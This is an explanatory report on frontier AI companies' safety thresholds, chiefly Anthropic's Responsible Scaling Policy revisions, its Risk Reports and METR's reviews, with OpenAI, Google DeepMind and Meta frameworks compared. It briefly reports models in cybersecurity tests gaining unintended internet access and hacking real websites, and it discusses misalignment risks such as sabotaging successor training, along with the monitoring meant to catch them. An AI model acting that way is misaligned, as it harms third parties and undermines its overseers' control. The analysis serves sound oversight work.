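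According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one of its goals, set in February, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would meet its deadline of 1 January 2027. It built an automated system, compared it with bug bounties held between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

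Anthropic chose this goal partly because it had a technical path that it expected to work. Such a goal can still drive progress if the company sets a harder one after meeting it. Anthropic did so in April, after launching its research projects on extreme security, when it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. But meeting a goal doesn't show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

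The Risk Reports are supposed to address that question. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether its models have crossed any thresholds and whether it is following its own recommendations. It must also argue that the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP make the final decision. If the argument relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

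The policy requires outside review only when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust ask for a review in other cases and gave it the power to approve reviewers.

### A narrower threshold for new weapons

On 26 May 2026, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gave its reason as wanting "to better track the threat model of concern". The two definitions differ in several ways:

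| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the AI | Significant | Enough to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Example of an attacker | A moderately resourced team with expert support | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Work covered | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it |
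| Potential damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | None given | What the team could do with the best AI models of 2023 |

The new threshold counts fewer kinds of help. A model that saved a team of experts months of work might have crossed the old threshold, but it doesn't cross the new one unless it can replace a leading specialist. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other ways AI could help. The new threshold is stricter in two other ways. It extends to less destructive weapons, and its fixed comparison with 2023 prevents each generation of models from making the next one's contribution look small.

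Models were close enough to the higher threshold for its wording to matter. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) still had the old definition. According to a summary by hugobowne, in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed the lower threshold, for known weapons, and found that it could save even experts substantial time. This is close to giving "significant" help to a team with expert support, although the old definition also required the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19. The following month, Anthropic changed the definition. It then judged that its next model, Mythos 5, had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

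Changing the threshold did little to help Anthropic avoid safeguards, even though the sequence looks like a company moving a threshold so that its models wouldn't cross it. Anthropic's own plan for models past the higher threshold was the same before and after the change, and gentic.news reported that the company applied protective measures for both thresholds to Mythos 5 anyway. The change did let Anthropic avoid declaring the threshold crossed. After such a declaration, it would have had to say in its next Risk Report whether it met the recommended standard, including security at about Level 4. The evidence doesn't show whether this influenced the wording.

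Even with better wording, weak tests will favour the conclusion that a threshold hasn't been crossed if the company assumes so until tests prove otherwise. gentic.news suggested adding intermediate warning levels, so that uncertainty would lead to more caution.

### The August 2026 ratings

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It rated all four main dangers low: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, known weapons and novel weapons. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model acts in ways its developer would find clearly objectionable. Anthropic had rated this risk very low in February. The rating for known weapons also worsened, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted, while the rating for automated research stayed the same.

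The analysis of misalignment is basically structured like a numerical risk model. As thezvi explains, it multiplies the probability of each kind of misalignment by the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. But the estimates are mostly words rather than numbers. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), severe misalignment that is widespread in a model but still unknown is "very unlikely", the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and safeguards are "likely" to prevent known misalignment from causing catastrophe. Readers can examine each step, but they can't multiply these phrases or compare the result with a numerical limit.

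Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". It chose "low" because it had become less certain, partly after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests, according to Webull. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. thezvi noted that Anthropic found this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI, and asked why anyone should be confident that its monitoring would catch a misaligned model.

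Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the misalignment analysis in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can test its reasoning, but they can't easily find a fault the company has missed.

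### Eleven months without filters

The Risk Report also disclosed a fault of that kind. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. People use such platforms to converse with models and rate their answers, which helps companies train and test the models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that about 50,000 people had access to models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

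The cause was a software setting intended only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and turned off the logging, so reviewers received no record of what the classifiers had missed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

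Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had typed on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke dangerous answers. This suggests that serious misuse was rare, if Sonnet 5 was good at recognising it. But the gap was still a risk, because Anthropic would not have noticed at the time if someone with harmful intentions had used the platforms.

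The gap conflicts with the company's reasoning about ASL-3. In May 2025, it excluded insiders from the security standard, reasoning that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. That same month, it began giving tens of thousands of contractors access to a model without safeguards. The deployment standard allowed lighter protection for internal work and trusted users, but only with access controls and monitoring. The contractors had weak vetting and no effective monitoring.

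Residual risk depends on both how well the safeguards work and how much of a model's use they cover. In the invented example of biological attacks, safeguards had to block 99.5% of misuse to keep added deaths to 10 a year. If they block 99.5% of misuse in the traffic they cover, but one attempt in 20 goes through a channel they don't cover, they block only about 94.5% of all misuse. Expected added deaths then rise to about 110 a year, even though tests of the classifiers would still show a 99.5% block rate.

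Anthropic published its first Risk Report and version 3.0 while the gap was open. So when the company rated the risk from known weapons in February and wrote that ASL-3 had "proved feasible", its safeguards were less complete than it believed. It has since revised the February rating. The episode shows that a company can sincerely report a residual risk that is lower than the real one, whichever way it set its limit. Since a mistake caused the gap, it isn't evidence that full coverage was too difficult or expensive. The new policy deserves some credit for the disclosure, because it requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous one.

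### The policy in December 2026

Version 3.4, from July, was still in force on 2 December. It revised the AI research threshold and required at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, to see a complete Risk Report. Anthropic explained that some information was important to the assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

In October, Anthropic added to its Roadmap a plan to produce a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company thought rules against deploying dangerous models might need to be combined with measures on the speed of research.

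Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Under the first RSP, Anthropic would have had to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.4 makes pausing voluntary, except in a few cases that depend on competitors.

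## What happened when Anthropic reached its AI research threshold?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It had rewritten the threshold four times since introducing it in October 2024. Anthropic originally worried that rapid progress could outpace its ability to assess and address new dangers, and that AI able to automate AI research might soon automate other kinds of research.

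### The two levels of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined gain from more computation and better algorithms.

At the lower level, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" about misalignment, identifying the most pressing risks from a model that pursued its own goals and explaining what the company had done about each. Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage. A model that does research for its developer could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

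By 10 February 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this level, but it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The company was therefore producing much of what an affirmative case requires without declaring that a model had crossed the threshold.

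Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single, much higher one. Anthropic removed a threshold just as it was becoming harder to say that its models fell below it. But the company kept the safeguard attached to that threshold, since its Risk Reports must now assess misalignment whether or not a model can replace a researcher. This is arguably better than waiting for an ambiguous test result. However, Anthropic no longer has an early warning level at which it would have to acknowledge that AI could do a junior researcher's job.

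The first Risk Report, also from February, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion but not the case for it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small, offered too few response options and counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion, but other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. METR also published a second review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the evidence inadequate.

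METR's other criticism was that the report concentrated on full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. Anthropic later met its threshold through this kind of acceleration.

### The current test

The threshold changed as follows:

| Version | Date | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
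| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: automating an entry-level researcher's work. Higher level: dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | One level, which included compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly of progress in AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Progress must actually be speeding up, not just be faster than it would be without AI |

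Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the baseline rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have done. It has to double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
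- It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from factors such as more staff or more computation.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic said that version 3.1's changes did not significantly alter the substance, although it acknowledged in the policy's changelog that the new wording of this threshold involved "some substantive changes" to match its intent. The July revision dealt with a less obvious case, in which progress would have slowed because ideas were running out, but AI tools kept it steady. AI would then be making an enormous difference, but new dangers would not arrive any faster than before. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count as reaching the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build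 better AI, which then helps even more.

Both changes made the threshold harder to cross than it was under a broad reading of version 3.0. The July change did not help Anthropic avoid the threshold, although its timing might look suspicious because it took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. It created an exception for steady or slowing progress, and Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

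### Progress and productivity

The distinction in version 3.1 matters because researchers may have to become many times more productive to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computation still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would ordinarily take three years.

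Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes more than tripling their speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computation for experiments matter equally. In that model, this rate grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra allowed for a range of about four to nine times, then raised the estimate to roughly ten because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

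*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If the threshold had been a doubling of productivity, though, Anthropic would probably have crossed it well before November.

### From "less than 2" to 1.97

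In August, Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code added to the company's production software. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is noted that it was less confident in that rating, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

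The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa wrote that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also thought the overall factor could plausibly be above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

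METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but that these models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

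### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a broader study of whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and the use of AI. They did not try out the unreleased models.

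METR's main public measurement used an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

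Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models made a lasting acceleration a more likely explanation, so outsiders who saw only released models could have missed it.

From all its evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic had probably doubled the pace at which its models were improving on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic's policy requires a different baseline, the fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed significantly. METR acknowledged that the period it used might have been unusually slow for Anthropic,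 in which case the increase over the policy's baseline would be smaller.

METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more computation for experiments as its researchers sped up. By Tadepalli's calculation, allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. The policy requires only that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, so a share of 40% might still qualify. But the objection shows that the answer depends heavily on a model of research that nobody has tested well.

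Readers can't settle the dispute because much of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a difficulty for a threshold about the speed of AI research, since the best evidence of dangerous acceleration may also help others to cause it. The redactions also leave the public dependent on METR's judgement, which METR regretted.

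Cotra concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material.

### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner traced how the description changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

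The day before, Anthropic had published the system card, or safety documentation, for Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count a doubling it expects. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be sued for leaving important risks out of a prospectus, which may explain why Anthropic told investors first.

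Relying on expectations is sensible for this danger. Test scores show how productive research was some months ago, so a company that waits for them to confirm a doubling will act late. But a forecast is even harder to check than a trend. The filing didn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them or when.

### What the crossing required

Anthropic's plan for this threshold is mostly work it had already begun. The company will complete ambitious security research projects, assess its models' alignment systematically, and keep central logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for threats from staff or AI systems. The plan also includes a goal on finding jailbreaks, and Anthropic had declared that goal complete in October. Anthropic's Risk Reports must describe progress on all this, and at least one outside expert must review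 the reports.

None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, but the policy does require delay in two situations that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon do the same, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also wait if every rival past the threshold can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

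Some of the policy's rules, including the strictest one on outside review, apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold. Anthropic based its decision on future models, so it could accept that it had met the threshold without having a model to which those rules clearly applied.

The earlier policy, version 2.2, would have been more demanding, at least as written. It still bound Anthropic to its promise to keep risks acceptable. A model at the lower level needed the affirmative case and ASL-3 security, and Anthropic could probably have provided both. The higher level required stronger security than ASL-3, and falling short could have forced a pause. Anthropic now recommends that developers at this threshold have security at roughly RAND's Level 4, but has not promised to reach it alone.

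However, the old text might not have applied in November. It depended on what a model was able to do, and Anthropic could have said that no existing model had crossed the higher level. It would have been harder to say this about the lower level. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but few companies expect that of an entry-level researcher either.

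A company has less reason to deny crossing a threshold when crossing it has few consequences. Version 3.0 may therefore have made it easier for Anthropic to reach this decision early and on uncertain evidence, which is what a cautious company should do.

### The training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

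The delay came less than three weeks after Anthropic reported meeting the threshold, but the company's policy didn't require the delay. Amodei presented the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards principles it wanted governments to make law, including speed limits on AI development. Amodei thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

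The six-week delay will probably do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and the January model can presumably benefit from its findings. The delay could still be valuable if Anthropic uses it to fix a serious weakness in its security.

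### Why a factor of two?

Anthropic explains why faster AI research is dangerous, but not why the limit should be double the old rate. Neither Version 3.4 nor the company's published explanations of its earlier revisions contain an estimate of the harm a doubling would cause.

A derivation would have to compare how soon a dangerous ability will arrive with how long it takes to build protection against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ability is two years away at the normal rate of progress and adequate protection takes 18 months to build. If the rate doubles, the ability arrives after one year and the world is exposed for six months. At 1.5 times the normal rate, it arrives after 16 months and the exposure lasts two months. The protection is ready in time only if progress is no faster than about 1.33 times the normal rate. If the protection took ten months to build, it would be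 ready two months early even if the rate doubled.

Anthropic would then need to estimate how much harm could happen during the gap and decide how much was tolerable. It would also need to consider many dangers at once, each with its own defences. The resulting limit might be more or less than two. A limit derived from harm in this way also depends on feasibility, because it reflects how quickly people can build safeguards.

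There is also no sign that Anthropic chose the factor of two based on what its safeguards could handle. Two is a round number that marks a large change in the pace of research, and the company acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. An earlier threshold would be useful because METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to show whether the pace has doubled.

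## How did OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set theirs?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all start from a description of severe harm, as Anthropic does. They differ most in how they decide whether a model with safeguards is safe enough to release.

| Company | Harm it starts from | Test for the remaining risk | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | December 2023, April 2025 |
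| Google DeepMind | Severe harm from misuse or from loss of control | Risks are at "manageable levels" | May 2024, February 2025, September 2025, April 2026 |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes | Risk is "moderate or lower" | 2025 (1.0 and 1.1), April 2026 |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, later changed to match California's law | Scores on two tests, until 2026 | Draft in early 2025, August 2025, December 2025, June 2026 |

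### OpenAI's first framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own (OpenAI, 2023). Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical on each. A model was rated high for weapons if, for example, it enabled someone who had taken an introductory biology course to create a biological threat.

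OpenAI rated its models without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if none was critical. This was a fixed limit on residual risk, although OpenAI expressed it in words rather than numbers, and it applied however expensive it was to withhold a model.

The limit was hard to apply because safeguards make a dangerous ability harder to reach but don't remove it, so the rating depended on how hard testers tried to get past them. OpenAI never estimated how much harm medium-rated models would do, so it did not base the limit on a tolerable number of deaths.

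### Version 2

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI cut the four levels to two, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one at the Critical level could open up new routes. OpenAI said the low and medium levels were not part of its practical work. But medium had also been the highest level allowed for a model with safeguards, so OpenAI needed something to replace that limit.

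The replacement rule required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a stronger requirement. In some ways it is, because staff must now set out the routes to harm and the evidence that each safeguard works. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from the time, found the new structure more sensible and the account of tests and safeguards clearer. But the review pointed out that OpenAI didn't specify how confident it had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

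OpenAI kept almost the same trigger for biology, which is still about helping novices create known threats. The revision therefore changed how much risk OpenAI may accept far more than it changed when the company must act. The old limit would have stayed in place even if safeguards had fallen short, but under the new wording it might not.

Version 2 also defined harm more precisely. The 2023 text already mentioned hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but OpenAI changed the severe harm or death of "many individuals" to that of thousands. These figures determine which dangers the framework covers but not its thresholds, because OpenAI did not publish a calculation that derives the thresholds from them.

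OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is only loosely connected to its definition of severe harm. A model is High if it removes the obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Anterola and colleagues estimated $67.9 billion a year in harm from a public model like Claude Mythos Preview. Such a model would probably be High, although that estimate is below OpenAI's figure for severe harm. Either OpenAI set the threshold more cautiously than its definition required, or it had in mind a rare attack far more damaging than ordinary crime.

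One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves AI is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The two companies attach different requirements to these levels, so the numbers needn't match. But like Anthropic, OpenAI hasn't shown how much harm would follow from its chosen speed, so readers can't tell whether the companies estimated the danger differently or just made different guesses.

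### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same revision. Its 2023 Critical level for persuasion described content that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets several criteria, including that the harm would be sudden or impossible to repair, and it concluded that persuasion didn't meet them. It now handles persuasion through its rules for users, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and through investigations of influence operations.

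thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that much of the response to persuasive AI has to come from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The criteria have a clear purpose, since a company has little chance to correct a sudden catastrophe. They also exclude slow damage to politics or public trust, even if it eventually becomes very large.

Feasibility may have mattered too. A filter can recognise a request for help with a pathogen much more easily than it can distinguish harmful persuasion from an ordinary speech or advertisement. Under the 2023 rules, a model rated high for persuasion could not have been released until safeguards lowered the rating. But OpenAI had not rated any released model above medium for persuasion, so the change didn't permit a release that the old rules would have blocked.

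### The first High models

OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The company had no firm evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon, and it called the decision a precaution. In June, it had already outlined how it was strengthening its safeguards, security and testing as its models approached the threshold.

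OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests and monitored conversations in real time. A fast classifier picked out those about biology, and a slower reasoning model judged whether the answers were dangerous. OpenAI could also ban users. As with Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 two months earlier, the safeguards were ready when the company needed them, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if they hadn't been ready.

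In February 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, had High capability in cybersecurity, and it again chose to treat the model as if it did. The safeguards included refusal training, automated monitoring, and a programme that gave verified security professionals fuller access. When the monitoring flagged a request as suspicious, OpenAI could send it to a less capable model.

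Safeguards are harder to design for cybersecurity than for biology because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Few people need instructions for growing a dangerous virus, but thousands of professionals look for flaws in software every day. A strict filter would block much of this legitimate work. Basing access on who is asking blocks less of it, but works only if OpenAI can verify its users.

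### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The release led to an argument about what version 2 required. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the framework calls for protections against misuse before public release and protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use, since a misaligned model with these skills might attack the company's own systems.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required protections against misalignment. The group argued that this broke both OpenAI's framework and California's frontier AI law, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

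OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these protections to apply only to a model that combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, although it had no definitive test and relied on indirect evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the text did not look ambiguous.

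A reasonable argument for OpenAI's reading is that a model unable to act for long without help is less likely to carry out a damaging attack by itself. But OpenAI published this reading with the model instead of amending its framework first. Anthropic had at least changed its footnote on insiders before it activated ASL-3. In both cases, outsiders can't tell whether the company had reconsidered the danger or found the safeguard too difficult.

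The protections don't seem to have been infeasible for long. In August, OpenAI began monitoring for misalignment in all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt the model.

OpenAI was still using version 2 of its Preparedness Framework when it released Astra in September. In a separate document on legal compliance published that May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach. After the Hugging Face incident, Axios reported that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules.

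### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The first set, introduced in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The company tests models for early warning signs so that it has time to prepare before they reach a critical level. In the first version, it also described increasingly strict levels of security against theft, but did not specify which level each dangerous ability required.

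In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added those recommendations, using levels that roughly follow RAND's scale:

| Dangerous ability | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Helping people with few resources to cause mass casualties | Level 2 |
| Helping with or carrying out severe cyberattacks | Level 2 |
| Greatly speeding up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Level 3 |
| Fully automating the work of an AI research team at a similar cost | Level 4 |

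The company based these recommendations on who might steal a model and what they could do with it. It reasoned that attackers with few resources would gain most from a model that helps make weapons, but probably could not steal one. A model that automates AI research needs much stronger protection because a thief could use it to build more powerful models.

This is reasoning from harm, but the argument about weapons leaves out the possibility that a skilled thief could publish the model for others to use. Anthropic's argument for excluding insiders from ASL-3 has the same gap. Level 2 may still be sensible if capable thieves have little reason to publish a model, but the company would need to estimate how likely publication is.

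Google DeepMind recommended Level 4, which Anthropic later declined to promise on its own. This is strong evidence that Google DeepMind didn't just write down what it could already do. It also called its levels recommendations, and allowed its own adoption of the measures to depend on whether other developers adopted them.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, worded the thresholds more like a risk calculation. A model reaches the weapons threshold if the help it gives to people with low or moderate resources would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Staff would need estimates like those in the worked example to apply this strictly. Google DeepMind (2025) promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and the framework had a section summarising its criteria for accepting risk, but it required only that the remaining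 risk be "manageable".

The same version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically change others' beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion five months earlier. Both companies based their reasons on severe harm but reached opposite conclusions about a similar danger. Starting from harm doesn't settle what a framework should cover, because companies can disagree about which harms count and whether they can measure them.

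Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed on 17 April. It added tracked capability levels alongside the critical ones in some areas, combined the sections on misalignment and AI research, and introduced a stricter security standard named Level 2+. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the new levels and the security standard as improvements, but called the governance section thin and noted that the company still relied mainly on its own judgement. Setting the new standard a half-step above Level 2 might reflect a new view of the threat, or the most that the company could add for now.

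### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta sets its thresholds by working backwards from catastrophic outcomes. Its staff and outside experts name an outcome, describe how someone could bring it about, and identify the abilities a model would need in order to help. They then test for those abilities. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, argues that thresholds set this way last longer, because catastrophic outcomes change less than the abilities of AI models do.

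One such outcome is that people with low or moderate skill gain access to known biological or chemical weapons of moderate impact. Another is the automatic discovery and exploitation of serious flaws in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta considers flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find. It doesn't define how many casualties or how much financial loss would make an outcome catastrophic, so its approach provides the first step in deriving a threshold from harm but doesn't set the limit.

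Meta's original framework, from 2025, relied heavily on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of these scenarios, and version 1.1 defined its thresholds in those terms. According to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Meta had to stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and safeguards couldn't prevent this. If a model only gave significant help, Meta had to add safeguards before releasing it.

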